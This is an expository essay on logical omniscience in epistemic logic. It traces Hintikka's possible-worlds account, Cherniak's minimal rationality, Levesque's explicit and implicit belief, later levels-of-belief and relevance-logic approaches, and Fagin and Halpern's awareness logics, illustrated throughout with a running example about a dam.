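# Explicit belief, awareness and limited reasoning as answers to logical omniscience

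## What logical omniscience demands and what a finite agent can do

Logical omniscience is the property of believing all logical truths and all logical consequences of one's beliefs. No human being has it. Someone who did would see how to solve a Rubik's cube at first glance and, as Hoek observes in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024), would have no reason to buy a calculator. Yet every agent in the standard logics of belief is logically omniscient. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use these logics, which descend from Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), to work out what agents believe. The problem of logical omniscience is how to describe believers who miss some consequences of their beliefs but can still draw others.

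### Belief as truth in every world

A possible world, in this literature, is a complete and consistent way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. A person with few beliefs considers many worlds possible, and each new belief rules some out. On Hintikka's account, an agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The formal version specifies those worlds first and derives the agent's beliefs from them. "Bp" abbreviates "the agent believes that p".

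Christopher Cherniak's paper *Minimal Rationality* (1981) gives the main philosophical case against omniscient agents, and a small example from it illustrates the definition. An agent believes "if it rains, the dam will break" and also believes "it is raining". Does it believe "the dam will break"? There are four kinds of world to consider, because "it is raining" and "the dam will break" can each be true or false.

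| It is raining | The dam will break | Compatible with both beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| true | false | no, since rain comes without a break |
| false | true | no, since it is not raining |
| false | false | no, since it is not raining |

Only the top row remains, and in that row the dam breaks. So the agent believes that the dam will break, whether or not it has ever considered the two beliefs together.

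The reasoning in the dam example applies to any beliefs. If a sentence q follows from several of an agent's beliefs, then q is true in every world where those beliefs are all true. They are all true in every world the agent considers possible, so q is true in those worlds too, and the agent believes it. A set of beliefs is closed under a rule if it contains the rule's conclusion whenever it contains the premises. The dam example needs only closure under modus ponens, the rule that takes "p" and "if p then q" to "q". The beliefs of Hintikka's agents are closed under every valid rule, however many steps a proof would take.

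Logically omniscient agents also believe every tautology, because a sentence that is true in all worlds is true in the ones an agent considers possible. Some tautologies are as simple as "it is raining or it is not raining", but others are too long to read in a lifetime. These agents also can't believe a sentence without believing every equivalent sentence, meaning every sentence true in exactly the same worlds. This seems harmless for "if it rains, the dam will break" and "if the dam does not break, it is not raining", but much less so when a mathematician would need years to discover the equivalence.

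Contradictory beliefs cause the worst problem. Suppose the agent also comes to believe that the dam will not break. No world makes all three beliefs true, so the agent considers no world possible. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds it considers possible, because there is no world to provide a counterexample. An agent that overlooks this one conflict therefore believes every sentence, including those unrelated to the dam.

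Hoek shows that there is little room to keep the innocent parts of logical omniscience and reject the rest. Suppose we keep only the principles that an agent who believes a sentence believes every equivalent sentence, and that an agent who believes "p and q" believes p and believes q. If q is any consequence of p, however remote, then p is true in the same worlds as "p and q". Whoever believes p therefore believes "p and q", and hence believes q. So agents must still believe everything that follows from any single belief. Hoek's Joe believes there are thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs in a box, but he may never have done the multiplication, and it seems wrong to insist that he believes there are 156 eggs.

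Hintikka offered his axioms for worlds in which everybody follows up the consequences of what they know. He did not suppose that people in our world do this, but he also meant the axioms as a standard for criticising them. Later logicians often keep his definition but rename what it defines. Levesque, for example, calls it implicit belief, written L, and reserves B for explicit belief, which is what an agent actually holds true and can act on.

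### Between assent and perfection

The agent in the dam example lives below the dam and does not want to drown, so it matters whether the agent draws the conclusion. Cherniak is also interested in how logic affects what people do. We predict what someone will do by working out what they believe and want. To find a hidden photograph, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches where the owner runs. The trick depends on the owner inferring from the smoke that there is a fire, and from the fire that the photograph will burn. Cherniak asks how much logical ability we assume in others when we make such predictions, and answers by eliminating the alternatives.

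One alternative is the assent theory, on which an agent believes all and only the statements it would affirm. The theory has some appeal because it makes people the final authority on their own beliefs, but it constrains only what they say. The agent below the dam can affirm that it is raining and that rain will break the dam, then go back to bed. It can also affirm that the dam will hold. None of this would count against its having the beliefs, so an observer who knew them all could predict only what the agent would say when asked.

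The opposite alternative is ideal rationality, which requires the agent to take every apparently appropriate action, meaning every action that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. To do that, it must find every useful consequence of its beliefs. Hintikka's closure demands even more, because it includes the useless consequences as well, but finding all the useful ones is already too much for any actual thinker, whose cognitive capacities and time have fixed limits. Cherniak calls this the finitary predicament. Even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy, thinking until the heat death of the universe, would still have infinitely many consequences left to draw, most of them too long to state.

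Ordinary practice supports this. In 1981 mathematicians had long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms they accept. They could not find out, but nobody concluded that they did not really accept the axioms. It would also be foolish to try to draw every useful inference, because that takes time needed for other tasks, such as packing the car.

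People predict each other's behavior from beliefs and desires, and neither extreme allows for this. Cherniak concludes that the condition they use lies somewhere in between. Under his minimal inference condition, an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently useful to it. His argument proves that there is a middle region but does not determine where in it the condition lies, which causes most of the later problems.

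The condition requires two abilities. An agent must choose to attempt some of the inferences that would help it, and it must succeed at some of those it attempts. Cherniak illustrates a failure of choice with an agent who takes a belief p and deduces "p and p", then "(p and p) and p", and so on. Every step is valid, but the agent never leaves the valley. An agent would lack the second ability if it asked the right questions, such as whether the dam will break, but could never answer any of them.

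Making some good inferences is still not enough, because something that behaves at random will eventually do a few sensible things, and one could then credit it with any beliefs one liked. Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", which means that the agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. He adds a parallel condition on consistency, under which a believer would remove some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs.

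On this account, believing the two premises does not settle whether the agent believes that the dam will break. The agent may sometimes miss the inference and still hold both beliefs. But if it would never make any useful inference of this kind, even with the water rising, it does not believe the premises.

### Which inferences, and when

A requirement to make "some" inferences would be weak if any selection counted, so Cherniak adds a theory of feasible inferences. It ranks empirically how hard different inferences are for a given reasoner, with the easier ones more likely to happen. Inferring "if not q then not p" from "if p then q" is easy. It is just as valid to infer "if everyone is a member, everyone is welcome" from "there is somebody such that, if she is a member, everyone is welcome", but most people have to stop and think about it.

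The ranking depends on the kind of thinker, not on logic. According to Cherniak's companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), every agent must be able to make some inferences, but there is no particular inference that every agent must be able to make. Even a creature that could not use modus ponens could count as a believer because of other things it can do.

Cherniak also uses feasibility to separate what a believer must do from what it ought to do. It ought to make all the inferences that are sound, apparently useful and feasible for it. To have beliefs at all, it has to make only some of them, since people forget and blunder without ceasing to believe things. Hintikka thought it irrational to believe p and not believe what p implies. Cherniak thinks this is true only when the inference is feasible and apparently useful, and that it is rational to ignore most of the sound inferences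 one could make.

The difficulty of an inference depends on memory as well as logical form. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) borrows from psychology the distinction between short-term memory, which holds about six items for under half a minute unless one repeats them, and long-term memory, which has no practical limit. Only beliefs in short-term memory can serve as premises, so other beliefs must be recalled before they can be used. In Cherniak's example, Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, yet he holds the match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Because he was looking for a light, he recalled what he knew about matches under "illumination" but not what he knew under "ignition".

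The same can happen to our agent below the dam. It learned about the dam from an engineer's report and about the rain by looking for its umbrella, and it has not had both thoughts at once. A critic might say that the agent cannot believe both, or that Smith had no opinion at the fatal moment about whether matches ignite things. Cherniak answers that Smith uses matches to light bonfires before and after. The critic would then have to say that Smith keeps losing the belief and getting it back, which is a worse explanation than a badly timed failure of recall.

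The result is two standards of rationality. If the agent has both beliefs in mind and still sees no danger, something has gone badly wrong, and observers will suspect that it did not understand one of them. If the beliefs are in separate files, the failure is ordinary. Better design could not remove the files. In Cherniak's phrase, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." A large memory is too slow to search from end to end, so it has to keep related items together and search only the likely places. If the files are too big, the search takes too long, and if they are too small, the agent misses connections everywhere.

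### How soon a perfect check becomes impossible

Cherniak's 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, sharpens the argument with complexity theory, which measures a task by the number of simple operations it takes (Mole, *Computational Complexity*, 2025). Suppose an agent uses a truth table to check whether its beliefs are consistent. Each line of the table assigns true or false to every independent sentence, and the beliefs are consistent if some line makes them all true. The dam example, with two independent sentences, needed four lines, and each additional independent sentence doubles the number.

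Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for twenty billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. An ordinary person has many more than 138 beliefs.

That number applies only to the truth-table method, the crudest one available. Good programs routinely settle formulas with thousands of independent sentences, because the formulas that come up in practice have a structure that allows shortcuts. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Cook (1971) proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that a fast general test for tautologies would yield a fast solution to every problem in the class NP, which contains,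 roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A fast general test for consistency would do the same, since a set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when the denial of their conjunction is a tautology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the conjecture that NP contains problems with no fast solution. If the conjecture is true, every method of checking consistency will be slow on some sets of beliefs, though it may be quick on many others, which is all a minimally rational agent needs.

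Philosophers now often discuss this problem in terms of probabilities. Gilbert Harman held in 1986 that finite beings must rely on all-or-nothing beliefs because keeping many probabilities up to date is too complicated, and in 1990 the computer scientist George Cooper proved that exact updating is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) accepts the difficulty but denies that probabilities are to blame. He retells Daniel Dennett's parable of three robots, all with yes-or-no beliefs, that must fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The second is built to deduce the side effects of its plans. It proves that the colour of the walls will not change, and the bomb goes off as it starts a proof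 about how often the wheels will turn. The third sits outside listing the implications it has decided to ignore.

Greco proposes that thinking has two stages. An agent first picks a small, simplified version of its problem and then reasons carefully within it, as a chess player considers only a few lines of play. Even probabilities may be manageable within the small problem, because computer scientists have developed good approximate methods since Cooper's proof. Greco says nobody yet understands how agents pick the right small problem. Cherniak's agent who deduces "p and p" fails at this first stage, so Greco's argument depends mostly on the first of Cherniak's two abilities.

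A defender of Hintikka can grant all of this and reply that theories idealise, as physicists do when they leave out friction. Cherniak thinks the better comparison is with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly believed to escape from burning things. Most of mathematics would be trivial for an agent who met the ideal, and real agents do not come close. Physicists can also add friction back into the equations and improve their predictions, whereas a theory in which inference takes no time or effort leaves out the questions of which inferences to make and when to stop, and no small correction restores them.

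The ideal is harder to argue against as a standard to aim at than as a description of what people believe. Cherniak relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Richard Feldman and Earl Conee's reply that some standards, such as those of artistic excellence, are beyond what normal people can meet. They may be right, but Cherniak's main claim would still stand, because an unreachable standard of good reasoning doesn't describe what anyone believes.

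### Is "some but not all" too vague?

Before Cherniak proposed his conditions, Dennett had asked "what will guide our choice?" if the standard of rationality is to be lower than perfection. Kwame Anthony Appiah later worried that Cherniak's conditions were too thin to characterise agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who clears up a few of its inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays. This agent satisfies the minimal consistency condition, but something is plainly wrong with it.

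Part of this objection fails because Cherniak offers necessary conditions for having beliefs and expressly declines to say whether they are sufficient, so he need not count the Tuesday reasoner as having beliefs. He replies to Dennett that psychology will guide the choice, since theories of which inferences a creature finds easy and how its memory works indicate where its reasoning is likely to fail. The remaining vagueness doesn't trouble him, since an imprecise warning can still be useful, as when we tell a guest that an antique chair is fragile without knowing what load would break it.

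The reply works better for types of people than for individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of an inference that is obvious to Alice but not to most humans. A theory of typical memory does not settle whether she must make it. The lower limit is also open to doubt, since one could perhaps predict the behavior of a creature that drank when thirsty and fled when hurt even if it had no logical ability. Cherniak can account for such cases only because he counts acting suitably on a belief as a kind of inference, even when no words are involved. This broad definition makes the claim that every believer makes some inferences easier to defend but less informative.

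The vagueness is more serious for a logician, because a logic has to fix which sentences an agent believes in a given model. Hoek explains why it is dangerous to require the easy inferences and excuse the hard ones. If an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs by one easy step, it also believes whatever follows from those new beliefs by another easy step, and a long proof is a chain of easy steps. Only inferences that take no effort at all can safely be automatic, since any number of them still takes no effort. Hoek suggests the step from "p and q" to p as a candidate, and complains that theories which treat beliefs as sentences, including Cherniak's, tend to draw the line beyond that point arbitrarily or vaguely. Cherniak does avoid the chaining problem, because he requires only "some" inferences and never every easy step.

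A logic of belief that improves on Hintikka's must therefore pass two tests. First, its agent must not be omniscient, so it must be able to believe both premises without believing that the dam will break. Second, the agent must still be able to reason, so the logic must account for the agent reaching that conclusion when it has the means and the need. The logician Ho Ngoc Duc later saw a dilemma here between omniscience and ignorance. Deleting closure passes the first test but brings back the assent theory, in which an agent can hold both beliefs and not act on them.

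## Levesque's explicit and implicit belief

The computer scientist Hector Levesque kept Hintikka's possible worlds but didn't use them for explicit belief. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984) uses them only to describe what is implicit in an agent's beliefs, meaning what the world would have to be like if those beliefs were true. Levesque was working on knowledge bases, the stores of sentences that programs consult to answer questions, and he wanted a notion of explicit belief that a program could compute. He also wanted it to depend less on how sentences are written than a list of sentences does, since an agent with a list could believe "p or q" without believing "q or p". He therefore modelled explicit belief with situations instead of possible worlds.

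### Situations

Unlike a possible world, a situation may leave a sentence undecided, or may support both the sentence and its negation. To allow this, Levesque treats support for a sentence's truth and support for its falsity as two separate matters. A model contains a set of situations and picks out a subset, called C here, of those compatible with what the agent believes. For each atomic sentence, such as "it is raining", the model lists the situations that support its truth and, independently, the situations that support its falsity. The rest follows by rules:

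- A situation supports the truth of "not p" if it supports the falsity of p, and the falsity of "not p" if it supports the truth of p.
- It supports the truth of "p and q" if it supports the truth of both, and the falsity if it supports the falsity of at least one.
- It supports the truth of "p or q" if it supports the truth of at least one, and the falsity if it supports the falsity of both.
- Bp is true if every situation in C supports the truth of p.
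- Lp is true if p is true in every possible world compatible with some situation in C. A world is compatible with a situation if it agrees with everything the situation supports.

"If p then q" is short for "not p or q", as in classical logic.

For Cherniak's agent below the dam, suppose C contains two situations. Situation 1 supports both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", and has no information about the dam. Situation 2 supports "it is raining" and "the dam will break", but neither of their negations.

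| Sentence | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Explicit belief (B)? | Implicit belief (L)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | supports | supports | yes | yes |
| If it rains, the dam will break | supports, because it supports "it is not raining" | supports, because it supports "the dam will break" | yes | yes |
| The dam will break | does not support | supports | no | yes |
| The dam will break or it will not | does not support | supports | no | yes |

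The agent explicitly believes both premises but believes the conclusion only implicitly. No world makes "it is raining" both true and false, so no world can agree with Situation 1. That leaves only the world described by Situation 2, in which the dam breaks.

In the last row, the agent fails to believe a tautology because Situation 1 is undecided. It supports neither "the dam will break" nor its negation, so it doesn't support their disjunction. Incoherent situations also let an agent believe a contradiction without explicitly believing everything. If Situation 1 supported "the dam will not break" as well, an agent with only that situation in C would believe the two premises and the denial of the conclusion, but it would have no explicit beliefs about the price of fish. Its implicit beliefs would still include every sentence, as they would for Hintikka's agents.

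Critics have asked what it could mean for a sentence to be both true and false. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) suggests thinking of two databases, one of sentences entered as true and one of sentences entered as false. If one clerk records that Alice graduated in 1986 and another that she graduated in 1987, the databases conflict, and in classical logic any claim about Bob's salary would follow.

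### Which beliefs force others

Levesque proved that explicitly believing one sentence forces an agent to explicitly believe another, in every model, if and only if the first entails the second in relevance logic. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed this kind of logic to rule out inferences whose premises have nothing to do with their conclusions. Levesque needs only the part that deals with "and", "or" and "not", where one sentence entails another if every situation that supports the first also supports the second.

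To prove this, suppose first that every situation that supports p also supports q. If all of an agent's situations support p, they all support q too, so the agent believes q. Now suppose p does not entail q. Then some situation supports p but not q, and an agent with only that situation in C believes p and does not believe q.

The agent still makes many inferences. It ignores the order of conjunctions and disjunctions and adds or removes double negations. It follows De Morgan's laws, which equate "not both p and q" with "not p or not q". It also treats "p and either q or r" as equivalent to "either p and q, or p and r". It believes a conjunction exactly when it believes both parts. If it believes p, it believes "p or q" for any q.

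The agent does escape Hoek's argument that believing a sentence means believing all its consequences. That argument assumed that agents cannot tell apart sentences that are true in the same worlds. "It is raining" is true in the same worlds as "it is raining, and the dam will break or it will not", but Situation 1 supports only the first.

### The cost of checking a belief

The same theorem gives a fast way to check explicit belief when the knowledge base and the query are both in conjunctive normal form. A sentence in this form is a conjunction of clauses, where a clause is a disjunction of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences. An agent that explicitly believes the knowledge base must also explicitly believe the query exactly when each clause of the query contains some clause of the knowledge base.

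This is because if a clause of the query contains a clause of the knowledge base, any situation that supports the knowledge base clause also supports the query clause. If it contains none, every clause in the knowledge base has at least one member that the query clause lacks. Choosing one such member from each gives a situation that supports only the chosen members, and so supports the whole knowledge base but not the query. In the dam example, the knowledge base has two clauses, "it is raining" and "it is not raining, or the dam will break". The query "the dam will break" contains neither. Choosing "it is raining" from the first clause and "it is not raining" from the second produces Situation 1.

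A program can run this test by comparing every clause of the query with every clause of the knowledge base, which takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. Checking whether the query follows classically is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are easy to verify. Here, one line of a truth table is enough to verify that the query does not follow. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method for checking this is fast in every case.

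However, the restriction to normal form hides a good deal of reasoning. In *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* (2004), Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque give two puzzles, each with eight clauses about seven objects. A typical clause says that a is P, or e is P, or f is P. In one puzzle it follows that some object is both P and Q, and in the other it does not, although the puzzles differ by only a single letter, apart from the order of the clauses. Neither puzzle contains a negation, and without negation relevance logic agrees with classical logic, so Levesque's agent has to see the answer immediately.

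The clause test requires this query to be in normal form, and conversion can make a query exponentially longer. "One of the seven is both P and Q" becomes 128 clauses, because each clause picks either P or Q for each object. With twenty objects there would be more than a million. The test is fast relative to the length of the converted query, not the original. Liu and colleagues note that the problem is co-NP-hard when queries aren't restricted to normal form, so it is no easier in general than checking classical consequence.

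### Perfect reasoning in a weaker logic

Vardi (1986) objected in *On Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* that Levesque's agents are perfect reasoners in relevance logic, and that people can't reason perfectly in relevance logic any more than in classical logic. The objection matters less for a program whose queries arrive in normal form, since the program can carry out the clause test without error. But it is decisive against the theory as an account of people, or of programs that must answer queries in any form.

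In *A nonstandard approach to the logical omniscience problem*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1995) constructed a nonstandard propositional logic and proved that Levesque's agents reason perfectly in it. In the textbook version, every state has a partner, and "not p" holds at a state if p fails at the partner. A sentence and its negation can then both hold or both fail at a state, as in Levesque's situations. No sentence built from "and", "or" and "not" is valid in this logic. Even "if p then p" is not valid, because it abbreviates "not p or p".

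The textbook therefore adds a stronger conditional, which holds at a state unless p holds there and q does not. Once agents have beliefs about such conditionals, every form of omniscience returns. An agent that believes "it is raining" and the strong conditional from rain to the dam breaking must believe that the dam will break. Situation 1 can't prevent this, because it supports rain without supporting a break, so an agent with that situation in C doesn't believe the strong conditional. Levesque's agent misses the conclusion only because "if p then q" in his logic means "not p or q".

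The failure of modus ponens also has an odd explanation. From "it is raining" and "it is not raining, or the dam will break", Levesque's agent must conclude "either it is both raining and not raining, or it is raining and the dam will break", and from there "the dam will break, or it is both raining and not raining". It fails to conclude "the dam will break" only because it allows for a situation in which it is both raining and not raining. If such incoherent situations are removed from C, modus ponens always works. People who overlook a consequence are rarely in this state. Cherniak's Smith overlooked one because he never put two of his beliefs together, not because he suspected that matches both ignite petrol and fail to.

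So the account passes the test of describing an agent that believes the premises about the dam but not the conclusion, though for the wrong reason. It does worse on the test of ability to reason, because the model doesn't represent the agent's thinking. The agent therefore has no way to reach the conclusion when the water rises.

The 1984 language also cannot express beliefs about beliefs, because neither B nor L can apply to a sentence that already contains one of them. Gerhard Lakemeyer later lifted this restriction, and Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) extended the logic to several agents.

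### Levels of effort

Levesque later gave up incoherent situations. In 2004, Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque argued that relevance logic requires too much reasoning in some cases, such as the puzzles, and too little in others, such as modus ponens. Their replacement has a series of belief operators, B0, B1, B2 and so on, each allowing more reasoning than the last.

At level 0 the agent starts from a set of clauses and applies unit propagation. When it has an atomic sentence or its negation as a clause on its own, it deletes the opposite from any clause that contains it. From "it is raining" and "it is not raining, or the dam will break", the agent derives "the dam will break". Each higher level allows one more case split. Suppose the agent knows that it is raining or the snow is melting, and that either would break the dam. Unit propagation can't start, because the agent doesn't know which of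 the two is happening. At level 1 the agent can suppose first that it is raining and then that the snow is melting. The dam breaks in both cases, so the agent believes that the dam will break.

Beliefs at level 1 and above are not closed under modus ponens. But if the agent believes p at level i and "if p then q" at level j, where p is atomic and q is a clause, it believes q at level i + j or lower. The solvable puzzle needs level 8. When the knowledge base consists of propositional clauses, checking a query against it at level k takes time at most proportional to the product of their lengths raised to the power k + 1. At level 0 this is the same bound as Levesque's in 1984, although the reasoning now includes modus ponens. However, the agent no longer gets "either p and q, or p and r" from "p and either q or r" without extra effort.

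Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, argue that no single notion of explicit belief is enough, because the effort an agent should make depends on its circumstances. They therefore use levels of belief, each describing what the agent would believe if it spent a given amount of effort. Their models use partial descriptions of the world that may leave sentences undecided but never contradict themselves. This also removes a defect of the earlier versions, in which an agent could not believe at level 0 "either Ann and Bob came, or Carol and Dan came" without believing one of the two alternatives. If the agent's information is finite, it believes every classical consequence of that information at some level. An agent with contradictory beliefs therefore believes everything at a high enough level, unlike the agent in Levesque's 1984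 logic.

Checking a belief stays manageable only while the level is fixed. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, proved that the task is PSPACE-complete if the level is part of the problem. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally think it contains harder problems than co-NP does. Limited reasoning can thus be harder to check than unlimited reasoning, because the reasoner has only a limited number of splits and must choose the right cases in the right order. Small levels may be enough in practice, and Schwering's earlier experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper supported this, though only for those two games.

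Levels capture the ability to reason much better than situations do, since more effort yields more conclusions. But they cannot represent an agent who believes the two original premises about the dam and misses the conclusion. At level 0 that inference is automatic, and so is a chain of a thousand similar inferences, because unit propagation runs until nothing is left to derive. Hoek's warning about chains of easy steps therefore applies. Klassen and colleagues also leave some other mechanism to decide how much effort to spend, and that decision is a large part of what Cherniak meant by choosing the right inferences.

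### A better conditional

Other logicians have kept the situations but replaced the conditional. Sedlár and Vigiani (2022), in *Relevant Reasoners in a Classical World*, use full relevance logic, in which "if p then q" is not an abbreviation for "not p or q". A situation supports the conditional if combining its information with any situation that supports p leads only to situations that support q. An agent can therefore believe "it is not raining, or the dam will break" without believing that rain would break the dam. The agent automatically believes the conjunction of its beliefs, but it can believe that it is raining and that rain would break the dam without believing that the dam will break. The model needs no incoherent situations to allow this. The approach works only in the weaker relevance logics. In stronger ones, including the two best known, E and R, "p, and if p then q" entails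 q, so the agent's beliefs are again closed under modus ponens.

Sedlár and Vigiani (2023), in *Relevant Reasoning and Implicit Beliefs*, restore Levesque's operator for implicit belief. They prove that, for sentences that do not themselves mention belief, an agent's implicit beliefs are exactly the classical consequences of its explicit ones. They present the agent as following Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with trivial consequences. An agent that believes it is raining need not infer that the dam will either break or not. It must still believe "it is raining or q" for every q, so some clutter remains. Levesque had introduced situations partly to make explicit belief efficient to check. But E and R are undecidable, and so are the logics of belief built on them, which means no algorithm can determine in every case whether a sentence is valid in these logics.

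## Fagin and Halpern's logics of awareness and local reasoning

Levesque's agent overlooks the danger from the dam only because it allows for incoherent situations. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern looked for more ordinary explanations of such oversights. Reichgelt's *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief* (1989) lists the four they gave: people may lack a concept, lack the time or computing power, not know a rule of inference, or never bring together things they learned in different contexts.

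The 1985 report by Fagin and Halpern contains three logics. The first extends Levesque's to several agents, who can have beliefs about beliefs, such as the belief that the engineer believes the dam is safe. Like Levesque's, it uses situations, which cannot represent an agent's limited time to reason. If an agent counts as aware of p when it explicitly believes "p or not p", then an agent aware of every atomic sentence in a tautology must believe the tautology, however long it would take to work out. This is because each of the agent's situations supports either p or its negation for every such sentence p, and therefore supports the tautology. The other two logics use ordinary possible worlds instead of situations and limit belief by other means.

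### A filter on implicit belief

In the logic of general awareness, a model specifies which worlds an agent considers possible, as Hintikka's models do. It also gives the agent an awareness set at each world, which can be any set of sentences. Three definitions follow:

- Lp is true if p is true in every world the agent considers possible.
- Ap is true if p is in the awareness set.
- Bp is true if both Lp and Ap are true.

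Suppose the agent below the dam considers only one world possible, in which it is raining and the dam will break, and that its awareness set contains only the two premises.

| Sentence | Implicit belief (L)? | In the awareness set (A)? | Explicit belief (B)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | yes | yes | yes |
| If it rains, the dam will break | yes | yes | yes |
| The dam will break | yes | no | no |
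| The dam will break or it will not | yes | no | no |

The agent fails to draw the conclusion without considering anything incoherent. But an awareness set can contain "p or q" and not "q or p", a dependence on wording that Levesque wanted to avoid. Fagin and Halpern considered this an advantage, because a program that starts with the left half of a disjunction may finish quickly on one version and get stuck on the other. The textbook by Fagin and colleagues asks readers to compute 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0, which is easier for those who see the zero first.

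The textbook also leaves the meaning of awareness open. Being aware of a sentence may mean being familiar with its concepts, being able to work out whether it is true, or being able to do so within a certain time. Each meaning suggests different conditions on the awareness set.

### The price of a tidy awareness set

If an agent believes p and "if p then q", and is aware of q, then it must also believe q. An agent can therefore fail to apply modus ponens only if it is unaware of q. Reichgelt finds this counter-intuitive, because such an agent must be aware of "if it rains, the dam will break" but not of "the dam will break".

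The obvious remedy is to require the awareness set to be closed under subformulas, so that it contains every part of each sentence in it. This makes explicit belief closed under modus ponens. If the agent explicitly believes p and "if p then q", it is aware of the conditional and therefore of q. It also implicitly believes q, because implicit belief is closed under modus ponens, so it explicitly believes q. By the same argument, an agent that explicitly believes p₀, "if p₀ then p₁", "if p₁ then p₂" and so on up to pₙ also explicitly believes pₙ, however long the chain is.

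The condition guarantees more than closure under modus ponens. An agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it explicitly believes any consequence that appears inside a sentence it is aware of. Suppose an agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is aware of the sentence "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, I win my bet". If the conjecture follows from the axioms, the agent explicitly believes the conjecture. It can still fail to explicitly believe consequences that appear in no sentence it is aware of, including many tautologies.

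Fagin and colleagues accept that, in their framework, an agent whose awareness is closed under subformulas must believe whatever follows from its explicit beliefs by modus ponens. They think this closure condition suits a program that evaluates every part of a sentence before the whole, but not an agent with limited resources, which can see that "p or not p" is true without working out whether p is. They suggest a weaker condition, that an agent aware of "p and q" is also aware of p and of q. An agent that believes a conjunction then believes both parts, a step Hoek thought might take no effort. The weaker condition does not lead to Hoek's unwanted result that agents believe everything that follows from a single belief, because when p entails q, an agent can be aware of p but not of the equivalent sentence "p and q".

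A stricter condition requires the awareness set to contain exactly the sentences built from a given vocabulary of atomic sentences. The agent is then omniscient within that vocabulary. It believes every tautology and every consequence of its beliefs that the vocabulary can express, because these sentences are in the set and are true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. This version cannot describe Cherniak's agent, because an agent that lacks the sentence "the dam will break" also lacks "if it rains, the dam will break", and so cannot believe the second premise.

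### Unawareness in economics

Economists nevertheless use this strict version. Schipper explains in *Awareness* (2014) that they want to study people who lack a concept but make no mistakes with the concepts they have. In his example, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the price by $20. A potential buyer has never thought of the lawsuit but is aware of a possible innovation, unknown to the owner, that would add $20. Each knows what the other is unaware of. Assuming omniscience within a vocabulary helps economists study whether the two would trade at $100, because it separates the effect of unawareness from the effect of bad reasoning.

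Economists usually model knowledge with events, which are sets of possible states, and not with sentences. The event "there is a lawsuit" is the set of states in which there is one. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that such a model leaves no room for unawareness if it meets four conditions:

- An agent unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
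- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- An agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- An agent always knows the event that contains every state.

Suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. By the third condition, she is also unaware of her own unawareness. By the first, she does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But by the second, there is no state in which she knows of her unawareness, so the event that she does not know of it contains every state. By the fourth, she knows that event, which is a contradiction.

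Awareness sets avoid this result because they can contain one sentence and omit another that is true in the same states. "The buyer does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true in every state, and so is "it is raining or it is not raining". In the proof, the two are the same event, but with awareness sets the buyer can be aware of the second sentence and unaware of the first.

Schipper has doubts about implicit knowledge in this setting, and compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but unfortunately was not aware of it. The model also describes the agents from the outside, since a buyer who saw it would learn about the lawsuit. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, add that people can know there are facts they are unaware of without being able to name one. The original logic cannot express this, so they extend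 it with quantifiers.

### What does the filter represent?

According to Schipper, Konolige (1986) objected early on, in *What Awareness Isn't*, to the use of a list of sentences in the semantics. Huang and Kwast's *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience* describes two computational readings of the list that Konolige also suggested. On the first, the agent computes all the consequences of its beliefs and discards those outside the awareness set, perhaps because its memory is limited. But, as Cherniak pointed out, nobody can compute all the consequences. On the second, the agent has a complete set of inference rules but abandons any line of reasoning that requires a sentence outside the awareness set. This is more realistic, but it does not match Fagin and Halpern's definition, which requires the agent to be aware of the conclusion but not of the steps in between.

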